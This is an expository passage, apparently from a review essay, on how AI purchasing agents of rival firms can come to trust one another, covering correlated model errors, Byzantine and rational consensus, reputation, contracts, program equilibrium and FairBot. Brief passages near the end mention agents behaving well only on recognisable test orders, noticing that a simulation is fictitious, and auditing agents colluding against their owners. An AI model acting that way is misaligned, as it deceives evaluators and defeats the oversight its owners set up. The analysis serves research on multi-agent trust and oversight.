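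A rival can also choose what the panel sees. If a confusing clause appears in one ordinary order in a thousand, it will barely affect the error rate measured on ordinary orders, but a rival who discovers it can put it in every order. An average error rate doesn't protect against this. The firms would need a limit on errors that holds for every order the rival could submit, which is much harder to establish by testing.

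He and Yu ran no experiment, and the figures in their worked example are invented. They also have a stake in the approach, because they develop OpenKedge, a system for controlling what AI agents may change in computing infrastructure, and propose votes of this kind for it. None of this affects the theorems, but the lack of an experiment leaves open whether real agents' mistakes are independent enough for a vote to help.

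### Whether different agents make different mistakes

Software engineers had hoped that if several teams wrote the same program independently, they would make different mistakes, which taking the majority output would then mask. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this with 27 versions written from one specification. The embedded-systems writer Jack Ganssle says each version went through a million tests. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that the versions were individually extremely reliable, but that several failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. The experiment shows that independently written programs can share faults, but it covered only one programming problem, so it doesn't establish how often they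 do in general.

Language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Part of this may be an artefact. If the answer key is wrong, for instance, the best models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will count it as a shared error.

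Shared errors limit what a vote can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which model is right when most are wrong. Weaker models also lowered the majority's score, but that alone wouldn't explain the result. Fifteen models that were each right only 75% of the time, and erred independently, would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

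Buying agents from different suppliers helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at how often two models both accept the same false claim. For models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and error correlation ρ, that rate is

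p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each model accepts 20% of false claims, two independent models would both accept the same one 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 only lowers it to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations within and across model families, respectively, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. With that method, the measured rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another method it rose slightly. A partner from a different family may be less accurate, so a more accurate checker can be more useful than a more different one.

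Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The firms could ask two agents separately whether a truck can carry 30 tonnes and whether 30 tonnes is over its limit. If both agents say yes to both questions, they share a mistake. But the test misses agents whose wrong answers are consistent with each other, and agents trained to be consistent will make mostly that kind of error.

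Most of these studies compare models in pairs, which isn't enough to determine e. If three agents each err half the time, and any two of them err together a quarter of the time, all three could err together a quarter of the time or never. The firms would have to test the whole panel together.

### When following the protocol costs something

A self-interested agent may know the right action and skip it to save effort. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) describes a service with this problem, in which people back up their files on one another's computers. Each user gains by storing many files elsewhere and doing little in return. Treating selfish users as Byzantine doesn't work, because the proofs require the number of Byzantine users to be well below the total, and every user may be selfish.

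Besides Byzantine agents, Aiyer and colleagues' model has altruistic agents, which follow the protocol even when that leaves them worse off, and rational agents, which depart from it whenever that increases their net benefit. The protocol is meant to work even if no agent is altruistic, so it has to be an equilibrium. This requires showing, for every message, that no agent gains by skipping it, altering it, or sending it early or late.

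An agent that signs a promise to store a file, and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, has given the other agents proof that it cheated. There is no such proof when an agent fails to reply. If A complains that B never answered, the others can't tell whether B ignored the request or A is lying. The protocol therefore has each agent refuse to communicate with an unresponsive partner until the missing message arrives.

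Being ignored by even one agent can be a serious threat. Suppose there are five agents, one of them Byzantine, and A needs three of the other four to support its proposal. If A has skipped a message to B, B ignores A. If the Byzantine agent also stays silent, only two possible supporters remain and A's proposal fails.

An agent might also lie to save bandwidth, claiming that a proposal never arrived so that it can send a short timeout notice instead of passing the proposal on. The protocol requires the notice to be as long as the longest possible proposal, so lying saves no bandwidth. Agents that send timeout notices too early or too late have to do extra work as a penance.

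The protocol needs N ≥ 3f + 2 agents, one more than the classical limit. If the proposer is slow, the other agents may close the round with a default value. The proposer prefers its own proposal and could obstruct them, so it takes no part in closing the round. The remaining 3f + 1 agents can close it.

Following this protocol is in an agent's interest only under fairly strong assumptions. Each agent must gain much more from the service than it gives up to take part, a trusted authority must control who joins, and rational agents must not collude. Each agent must also assume that f Byzantine agents are present and will do it as much harm as they can. In the five-agent example, if A thought Byzantine agents were rare, it might skip the message to B and expect to find three supporters anyway.

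### When agents want different outcomes

The backup service's users care mainly about how much work they do, but purchasing agents also care which day is chosen. *Rational Consensus* (Halpern and Vilaça, 2020) studies agents that most want their own preference chosen but would accept another choice over no decision. The paper requires fairness, meaning that each working agent's preference has at least a one in N chance of being chosen, where N is the number of agents. It also requires validity, meaning that some agent wanted the chosen value.

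They prove that if even one agent might crash, no fair procedure is safe from an agent that knows who will crash and when. Suppose A, B and C want Tuesday, and D wants Thursday. If nobody crashes, a fair procedure must give Thursday some chance. If D crashes before sending anything, nobody else knows that D wanted Thursday, so the others must choose Tuesday to satisfy validity. Let D crash a little later each time, so that one more of its messages gets out. At some point, a single extra message, say to B, first gives Thursday a chance. B wants Tuesday, so B gains by pretending that the message never came. The others can't catch B, because D could have crashed just before sending it.

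B can exploit this only if it knows enough about D's crash. When agents know only how likely different crashes are, Halpern and Vilaça do find an equilibrium, as long as f + 1 < N. They assume that all agents are equally likely to crash and that news from a crashing agent will very probably reach another working agent.

One procedure picks a working agent at random and adopts its preference. A known theorem about voting shows that few other procedures give agents no reason to misreport what they want. But the majority doesn't always win. If three working agents prefer Tuesday and one prefers Thursday, the procedure picks Thursday a quarter of the time.

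In a simpler version of the random draw with ten agents, B might crash after telling only A what it wanted. A could then pretend to crash too, keeping B's preference out of the draw and improving its own chance from one in ten to one in nine. The final procedure considers only agents that still appear to be working, so an agent that fakes a crash early risks losing its place in the draw. It also splits the random numbers into shares that the agents combine only at the end, so nobody knows the winner while there is still time to interfere.

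An agent that detects cheating abandons the decision, and this threat keeps the others honest because they all prefer either day to none. But an agent that carries out the threat also hurts itself. Halpern and Vilaça make the threat credible by assuming that an agent who sees another cheat believes the cheating has already ruined the decision, and so loses nothing by abandoning it. A firm that urgently needs cement might not believe that. The result is also limited to crash faults, messages that arrive on time, and agents that cheat alone.

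### Allies who doubt each other

Even agents with the same goal may have reason to abandon a protocol. Townsend's MIT lecture *Mechanism Design & Incentives vs. Protocols & Notions of Trust* (2025) presents an example by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin. In their version of the two generals problem, only general A knows whether the enemy is unprepared. If the enemy is unprepared, A sends a message, and the generals exchange confirmations until a messenger gets lost.

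If the generals simply obeyed orders, they could attack whenever A's first message arrived. But suppose each messenger has a one in ten chance of getting lost, and A hears nothing back. Either A's message or B's reply was lost, and there is a 53% chance that it was A's message. If a failed attack would do more harm than a victory would do good, A won't attack. B foresees this and won't attack without hearing from A again. The same reasoning applies to every later message, so neither general ever attacks when the enemy is likely enough to be prepared.

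Forbidding B to reply solves this problem. A then has no missing reply to worry about and can be 90% sure that the message arrived. That is enough for A to attack if the loss from a failed attack is less than nine times the gain from a victory. Generals who act on their beliefs are therefore better off without confirmations, though confirmations would do no harm if the generals were bound to ignore them.

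### Agreeing on many objectives, or among fewer agents

The firms may also have to agree on things other than a day, such as how to weigh price against punctuality, noise and safety. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies N agents, human or artificial, that judge M objectives. They count as agreeing when, for every objective, any two agents' estimates of its expected value are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. This is looser than consensus because no agent has to commit to a decision.

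Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to MN² log(1/ε). Doubling both the number of firms and the number of objectives multiplies this bound by eight. Greater precision raises it more slowly, because each halving of ε adds the same amount. For a restricted class of protocols, in which each bit can shift beliefs only by a limited amount, the bound becomes MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)). Here D is the smallest number of possible situations for any objective, and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. When D is large, most of the bits in this bound go to reconciling those beliefs.

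These bounds apply even to honest, perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi also gives procedures that reach agreement, so the difficulty is how much communication they require, and recommends settling on a short list of objectives. The bounds describe how the required communication grows in the hardest cases, so they can't be used to predict how many messages four firms will need. The model also leaves out conflicts of interest, such as a rival's agent that agrees with every estimate but still wants the delivery to fail. The agents in the model start with different beliefs and information, but they are all estimating the same quantities.

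Another way to reduce the overhead is to require fewer agents to agree. *IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) defines the imperfect Byzantine generals problem, in which either at least k of the honest agents able to act do so, or none does. If all the honest agents are able to act, at least k must. This suits a shared truck that pays for itself once any two firms join, where the only bad outcome is one firm paying alone.

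In their procedure, each willing agent announces that it is willing to act. In every later round, it continues only if it counts at least k + t such announcements, where t is the number of attackers. Attackers can fake at most t of these, so at least k must be real. In the final round, an agent acts if it counts at least k. The attackers' best plan is to let only a few honest agents continue and then trick them into acting alone. This works only in the round just before the decision, because if there were another round, those few would see too little support and drop out. A shared random device therefore decides when to stop and keeps the number of rounds secret. If it picks a number from 1 to 20 with equal chance, the attackers succeed at most 5% of the time.

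With k = 2 and two attackers, this requires four honest agents, or six agents in total, one fewer than full agreement requires. Mao and colleagues tested the procedure in simulated games such as hunting prey in groups. It scored at least 96% for robustness in seven of eight settings but only 51.5% in the eighth. The relaxed problem doesn't suit choosing a delivery day, because any firm outside the agreement would still get no cement.

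## Mechanisms that could make trust rational

Two purchasing agents that exchange stock forecasts only once will both defect, given the payoffs used earlier: 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Cooperation can be rational only if a mechanism changes the payoff for defecting or lets each agent make its choice depend on the other's.

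Tewolde and colleagues analyse four arrangements that can make trust rational: repeated dealings, reputations, mediators and contracts. They prove that under each one, agents can sustain in equilibrium any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, the result also requires that further dealings be likely enough. Mistrust can still persist under these arrangements, because if every agent expects the others to defect and turn down any contract, no agent gains by behaving differently.

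### Repeated dealings

Suppose that after each exchange there is a probability δ that the two agents will deal again. Both follow the same rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect permanently. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 2 in every round, and the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets 3 now and 1 in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

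2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. With these payoffs, a defector gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperation pays if the agents expect at least one more round on average.

The agents must not know which round is the last. If they know that the tenth forecast is the final one, nothing deters them from defecting on it. Defecting on the ninth then has no later consequences for them, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier forecast.

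No outsider has to enforce this arrangement, because each agent punishes the other by withdrawing cooperation. The threat is credible, since an agent that expects permanent defection does best to defect too. For the same reason, the punishment is hard to end. If a late truck triggered it and the supplier has since replaced the driver, an agent that resumes cooperating alone gets 0 instead of 1. A gentler rule, tit for tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. Leaving noise aside, it needs the same δ here, because cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2 in the next round, if there is one.

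Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can build a history by observing only each other's moves. A can ignore C's goals as long as C values future deals enough. With δ = 0.9, the agents expect nine more rounds, so C would lose the value of nine ordinary deals by defecting. Defection becomes profitable when a single order is worth more than that. Self-interest alone can then lead an agent that started with no hostile plan to defect, which is the "last-mile betrayal" that Reid and colleagues warn about. Repetition also doesn't reveal competence, because an agent that means to cooperate but sends wrong forecasts looks like a defector.

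### Reputation

Firms that rarely meet the same partner twice can punish defection collectively if they can see one another's records. Suppose every firm defects on any partner whose record shows a defection. A firm that cheats then gets 1 in each later round instead of 2, as it would in repeated play with one partner, so the threshold is again δ = 1/2.

A record that shows only that an agent defected, and not why, undermines this scheme, because agents patient enough to protect their own records will be unwilling to punish cheats. Suppose C, whose record is clean, meets a known cheat. By defecting, C gets 1 instead of 0, but the defection goes on its record, and C then loses 1 in every later round. If δ is above 1/2, C does better to cooperate, and the cheat gets 3.

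The obvious fix is to excuse defection against cheats. Other agents then need to know whom C defected against, what that partner had done before, and to whom. Otherwise C can exploit an honest partner and claim it was punishment. Tewolde and colleagues prove their theorem for a version of reputation that includes this chain of past partners. With the plain record, they get only a weaker kind of equilibrium, which may depend on threats that agents would not want to carry out. With the longer record, agents can also identify those that cooperate with everyone and so leave others to punish cheats.

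Even a complete record won't deter C from defecting if C can collect its extra 1 and return under a new name. An entry fee F deters this if δF > 1, which means a fee above about 1.1 when δ = 0.9. Established agents could instead defect on each newcomer for its first two rounds, since at the same δ one round isn't quite enough to deter C. Either way, honest newcomers lose out because of what others have done. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that, in a large population whose members can change names and sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than imposing such a loss on newcomers.

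Reputation supplies the missing history, which gives some evidence of competence on similar tasks. It makes C's goals harmless under the same conditions as repetition does. All the participants punish defections, but they depend on the record keeper, who could delete a friend's defections or invent some for a rival.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that chooses a move for any agent that delegates to it. An agent can still choose its own move. Suppose the mediator announces in advance that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for the delegating agent if only one does. The table gives one agent's payoff.

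| One agent's choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates directly | Other defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperates directly | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defects directly | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the other agent delegates, an agent gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so delegation by both is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but a suspicious agent risks nothing by delegating, because delegating is never worse than defecting directly. In a repeated game, it risks a payoff of 0 in the first round by cooperating.

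A therefore needs to know the mediator's plan, not C's history or goals. The mediator must see who has delegated and must control the move. If C delegates but supplies the stock figures, it can defect through the mediator by giving false ones. C can also give wrong figures by accident, so the arrangement doesn't remove doubts about competence.

The mediator enforces the arrangement, and the agents have to trust it instead of each other. It might favour one firm or fail. Each of the four firms would have to vet only the mediator instead of three counterparties, and they could check its conduct against its public plan. However, if the plan has the mediator cooperate only when all four firms delegate, one broken agent would end cooperation for everyone.

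### Contracts

A contract can change the payoffs directly. Suppose both agents agree that if one defects while the other cooperates, the defector pays the cooperator x.

| One agent's payoff | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2 | x |
| Defects | 3 − x | 1 |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 2 > 3 − x and against a defector if x > 1, so both conditions hold when x is more than 1. With a payment of 1.5, for example, an agent that cooperates gets 2 instead of 1.5 against a cooperator and 1.5 instead of 1 against a defector, so it should cooperate whatever it believes about the other agent.

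Both agents have to sign the agreement. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that unilateral promises of payment will not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

The contract also needs someone who can establish who defected and collect the payment. Proving defection to someone else is harder than under repetition, where A only has to satisfy itself. If a court would uphold A's claim half the time, C expects to pay only half of x, so the agreed payment has to be more than 2. A firm with no assets may never pay. The agents could each leave a deposit with a third party, but that party could keep the money. They might trust it because it could lose its licence or has a long record, but then the contract depends on regulation or reputation.

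A contract compensates A for a bad forecast whatever the cause, so it protects A against incompetence as well as bad faith. But it makes C's goals harmless only if C gains no more from defecting than A supposes. If C is a rival that would earn 50 from a failed delivery, for example, it will still defect and pay the 1.5 in compensation.

### Costly signals

An agent can also try to show what kind of agent it is. Talk won't do, because an untrustworthy agent can say the same things. The signal has to be an act that is worth its cost to a trustworthy agent but not to an untrustworthy one:

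- cost to a trustworthy agent < its gain from being trusted
- cost to an untrustworthy agent > its gain from being trusted

The act can cost both agents the same, provided that the one who intends to stay gains more from being trusted. Suppose C intends to stay in the market, with δ = 0.9. Trust raises its payoff from 1 to 2 in each of an expected ten rounds, a gain of 10. A fraudster who intends to defect once and leave gets 3 instead of 1, a gain of 2. If C spends 5 on equipment that only a long-term supplier could use, A can infer that C means to stay. Any cost between 2 and 10 would work, although C loses whatever it spends.

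*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, uses this idea to explain how states overcome mistrust. A peaceful state makes a concession large enough that an aggressive state would be unwilling to make it, but small enough that the peaceful state can survive if the other side takes advantage. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War, when Soviet concessions under Mikhail Gorbachev persuaded Western governments that Soviet aims had changed. Reassurance matters most when the reason for mistrust has gone, because good behavior alone does not distinguish a reformed state from an aggressive one waiting for an opportunity.

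The inequalities also explain why good conduct on small orders is weak evidence of trustworthiness. Suppose C fills thirty orders, each a twentieth of the normal size. A rival gives up at most 0.05 by cooperating on each, or 1.5 in total, and then gains 2 by betraying A on a full-sized order, so the record does not distinguish an honest supplier from a rival. If the betrayal were worth 50, an honest supplier expecting to gain 10 would lose more than that by sending a signal strong enough to set it apart.

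A costly signal gives A direct evidence about C's goals, and no one has to enforce anything after C has sent it. But A has to observe the cost as well as the act, because A learns nothing about C's goals if C's owner secretly got a refund on the equipment.

### Programs that compare their code

Software agents, unlike people, can read each other's decision rules before acting. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers players who each submit a program to a shared computer. Each program is both a set of instructions and a text that the other program can read. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

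The two programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium in the choice of programs, even though the agents meet only once and no one fines a defector. In games with more players, each program can check all the others and punish the owner of one that differs as severely as the game allows. Tennenholtz proves that such programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure under that punishment.

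Comparing program text requires no history between the players, and each player's goals become harmless because its program already fixes the move. But the test is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the two defect on each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two suppliers that wrote the same rule independently would almost certainly fail the test. A program could carry a list of acceptable partners, but someone would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

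### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program bases its choice on what its opponent will do rather than on how the opponent's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. They always cooperate, even though mutual defection also seems consistent with their rules.

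The reason is Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that can prove statements about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. For any statement X, if the system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X.

The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence L, "if L is provable, then X is true." Suppose that L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of X. By the assumption about X, X is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, X is true, which is L itself. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves L, and from L it proves X.

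To apply the theorem to two FairBots, let X be the statement "both programs cooperate".

1. Suppose X is provable. Then there is a proof that A's program cooperates and a proof that B's does.
2. A's program looks for a proof that B's cooperates, finds it and cooperates. B's program does the same, so X is true.
3. These two steps rely only on the text of the programs, so the formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true".
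4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves X.
5. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will, so no opponent can exploit it as long as the formal system proves only true statements. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that two copies of a FairBot that searches only proofs up to a length limit will cooperate once the limit is high enough.

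FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but exploits programs that always cooperate. A firm might not want its purchasing agent to exploit a partner it will deal with again.

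Cooperating by default can lead to mutual defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) compares the limited FairBot with a lenient program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two lenient programs both defect if their proof searches are long enough. A proof that they will defect would make them do so, and Löb's theorem then guarantees that the proof exists.

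When FairBot meets the lenient program, FairBot defects and gets 3, while the lenient program cooperates and gets 0. This was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it with a symmetry argument. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns any valid proof in their system into another of the same length. So either both programs find the proof they are looking for, or neither does. They can't both find one, because FairBot would then have proved that its opponent cooperates when the opponent actually defects. Since neither finds a proof, both fall back on their defaults, and FairBot exploits a program that cooperates with it.

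A computer has checked the proofs of these results, which run to about 159,000 lines in the proof language Lean and were written mostly by AI agents. The checking showed that a program previously described as cooperating with an unconditional cooperator defects against everyone. Lamport and colleagues' warning about plausible informal arguments applies here too.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can simulate the other program instead of proving things about it. If each program always simulated the other, the simulations would nest without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

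When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright. Every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. With ε = 0.05, the chain contains 19 simulations on average. An unconditional defector gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. If ε is at most 1/2, this is no more than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

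This is the same threshold as for repeated dealings, with 1 − ε in place of the continuation probability δ. Each simulation acts as an earlier round, and the program plays a version of tit for tat inside a single game, so the agents get the benefits of repeated dealings without having dealt with each other before.

Programs that use different methods can also cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. The simulating program copies its opponent's behavior, so to FairBot it is much like another FairBot. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself does not cooperate with either.

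Simulation is harder to use in groups of more than two. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that a program that simulates two opponents starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average at each step, or 1.9 when ε = 0.05, so the process may never finish. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, would let it finish, but then A might see C defect without knowing whether C was cheating or punishing D, an ambiguity that reputation records share. The paper solves both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go and lets each program see the full simulated history. Without shared random numbers, simulating programs can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

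### Partial transparency and collusion

Real agents rarely see each other's complete code. A might know only which company built C, or how C answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by having each program assign a probability to each opponent it might face. The program cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a high enough total probability.

Partial information helps only if it reveals something about what the opponent does. Suppose each agent could always switch to a program that looks the same to its opponent but makes any move the agent likes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium outcomes are then those of the original game, at least when agents don't choose their programs at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing C on a hundred sample orders has this weakness, because C can behave well on those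 orders and differently on the rest. The tests deter C from doing this only if it can't tell them from real orders.

Duclaux and colleagues also calculated how much transparency cooperation requires among eight simple programs, using payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the available information removes. When programs had to be 80% confident before cooperating, and learned how their opponents behaved, mutual defection was the only equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 0.14 when programs had to be 50% confident, and full transparency when they had to be certain.

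These thresholds apply to eight hand-picked programs. The results of some match-ups also depend on an assumed answer to an unsolved question about the length of proofs. If that answer is wrong, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

Owners sometimes want their agents not to cooperate with each other. Suppose the four firms appoint two agents to check each other's invoices and report any padding. Each agent gains by reporting the other, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation means colluding against the firms. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that people who set agents to oversee one another should control how much the agents can learn about each other. The firms would want transparency between their purchasing agents but not between their auditing agents, which is difficult to arrange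 if the same model does both jobs.

### Learned systems and swapped code

All the programs above are a few lines long, but a language-model agent's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and reading them doesn't show what the agent will do. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Even ordinary code can be too hard to analyse. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) recalls a tournament in which arbitrary programs could read each other's source code, and the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

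Simulation avoids part of this objection, since A can run C's model without understanding it. But C's owner would have to hand over the whole model, its instructions and any private data that affect its choices. The model would also have to behave in the simulation as it does in reality. A simulated program in Cooper and colleagues' construction can't tell that it is in a simulation, but a language model might notice that the order it is reading is fictitious.

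A language model can write a short program to act for it, as models do in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). The other side can read and test the program, and sometimes prove things about it, even though the model that wrote it remains opaque. This works for decisions that fit into a short rule, such as releasing a payment when a signed delivery note arrives. For a judgement such as whether a building site will be ready on Thursday, the program would have to call the model again, which the other side can't inspect.

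Glass replaces code with a description of each player's strategy in ordinary language, which a language model interprets. This allows strategies that no one could write as a short program and descriptions that differ in wording, but the interpreter can misread a cooperative strategy as a hostile one. In Glass's game, the interpreter also makes the decision, so a player can't depart from its description. A firm that only published a description of its agent's strategy would be making an ordinary promise, which the agent could break.

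The code that C shows must be the code that C runs. If C can show a FairBot and then run a program that always defects, A learns nothing from reading the FairBot's code, and two agents that can both do this will return to mutual defection. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by having the shared computer run the same programs that the players' programs read, but the players then have to trust the computer's operator. Firms that keep their agents on their own machines would need attestation and would have to trust the maker of the hardware behind it.

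Even then, the program only chooses a move. Tennenholtz notes that the computer that runs the programs need not be the authority that carries out their choices. With perfect attestation, a firm's program could choose to send an honest forecast, and an employee could still type in a false one.

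## Models of why mistrust outlasts its cause

Even under a good mechanism, an agent will sometimes appear to betray another because a truck breaks down or an employee mistypes a forecast. A supplier may repair its truck within days, yet a customer may still avoid the supplier a year later. Modellers have found several ways this can happen, and in most of them the agents reason sensibly. A remedy that works in one case can fail in another.

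### Missing evidence

Suppose A orders from C only while C's share of successful orders is above 0.6. C has filled four orders and failed one, so A estimates its reliability at 0.80. Then C fails twice. Its record is now four out of seven, or 0.57, and A stops ordering from it. C's true reliability may be 0.95, but A's estimate stays at 0.57 because A places no more orders. One more successful order would raise the estimate to 0.625, and A would start ordering from C again.

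If a supplier as good as C starts with that record and its failures are independent, the chance that A ever drops it is about 0.3%. For a supplier with a true reliability of 0.80, still well above A's threshold, the chance is about 11%. Mistaken trust in an unreliable supplier doesn't last. If a supplier that fails half the time starts with the same record, A keeps ordering from it until A has seen enough failures to stop.

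In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) use the term "hot stove effect" for the tendency to keep avoiding something after a bad experience, even when it is no longer harmful. The term comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

The bias can appear even if A orders less instead of stopping altogether. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who samples twice from a source with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner then takes ten more samples if the first two looked good, but only one more if they looked bad. The final estimate averages −0.14 and is negative 59% of the time, because bad early results are diluted by fewer later ones. Perfectly rational learners, who allow for the size of their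 samples, have no bias on average. But Denrell proves that when results are normally distributed, most of these learners still end up too pessimistic, while a minority are optimistic enough to balance the average.

A has reached what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines this as a state in which each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would happen if a player tried something else. A expects C to fail on 43% of its orders, so it places none and never sees anything to contradict that estimate. In an ordinary equilibrium, A would also have to be right about the orders it doesn't place, and it would go back to C.

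The trap depends on A learning about C only by dealing with C and judging each order by its immediate return. A could instead place a small order with every rejected supplier now and then, accepting any loss in exchange for information. Denrell and March find that slower or less precise learning also reduces the bias, though it means staying longer with suppliers that really are poor. If A has reason to believe B, it could also ask B about C, since B's orders from C may have gone better.

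Mistrust is harder to escape when an agent generalises. Klein and Marx (2018), in *Generalized Trust in the Mirror*, simulate agents that play one-off games with strangers and use the results to estimate how trustworthy strangers are in general. An agent with a low enough estimate stops relying on anybody, not just on the partner that let it down. In the simulation, trust was harder to establish and easier to lose when agents stayed in one place, perhaps because agents recover from a bad run by meeting new partners. Earlier research had suggested that people who stay in one place build trust more easily.

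### Retaliation under noise

An agent with no beliefs about its partner can also keep defecting because its rule requires it. Suppose that in the stock forecast example, with the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each move has a 1% chance of coming out wrong. Two agents that permanently punish any defection have an even chance of making an error within about 35 rounds. After the first error, both defect permanently, apart from further errors, even if it was a typing mistake that took a minute to fix.

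When one of two tit-for-tat agents defects, they start taking turns to defect. Tit for tat looks more forgiving because it punishes each defection only once, but the partner copies the punishment. The table shows what the two agents do next from each of the four possible states. The first letter is A's move and the second is B's, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| This round | Next round, no error | A's move goes wrong | B's move goes wrong | Both go wrong |
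|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | CC | DC | CD | DD |
| CD | DC | CC | DD | CD |
| DC | CD | DD | CC | DC |
| DD | DD | CD | DC | CC |

Each column contains every state exactly once, so if the four states are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next, whatever errors occur. Because errors let the pair move between all four states, the probabilities approach this even split from any starting point. Each agent cooperates in two of the four states, so in the long run it cooperates half the time.

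The error rate affects only how quickly cooperation decays, not the long-run result. With 1% errors, each agent's chance of cooperating is 75% after 34 rounds and 55% after 114. In the long run each agent earns an average of 1.5, the mean of the four payoffs, which is what two agents would earn if they chose by tossing coins. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) gives the same average.

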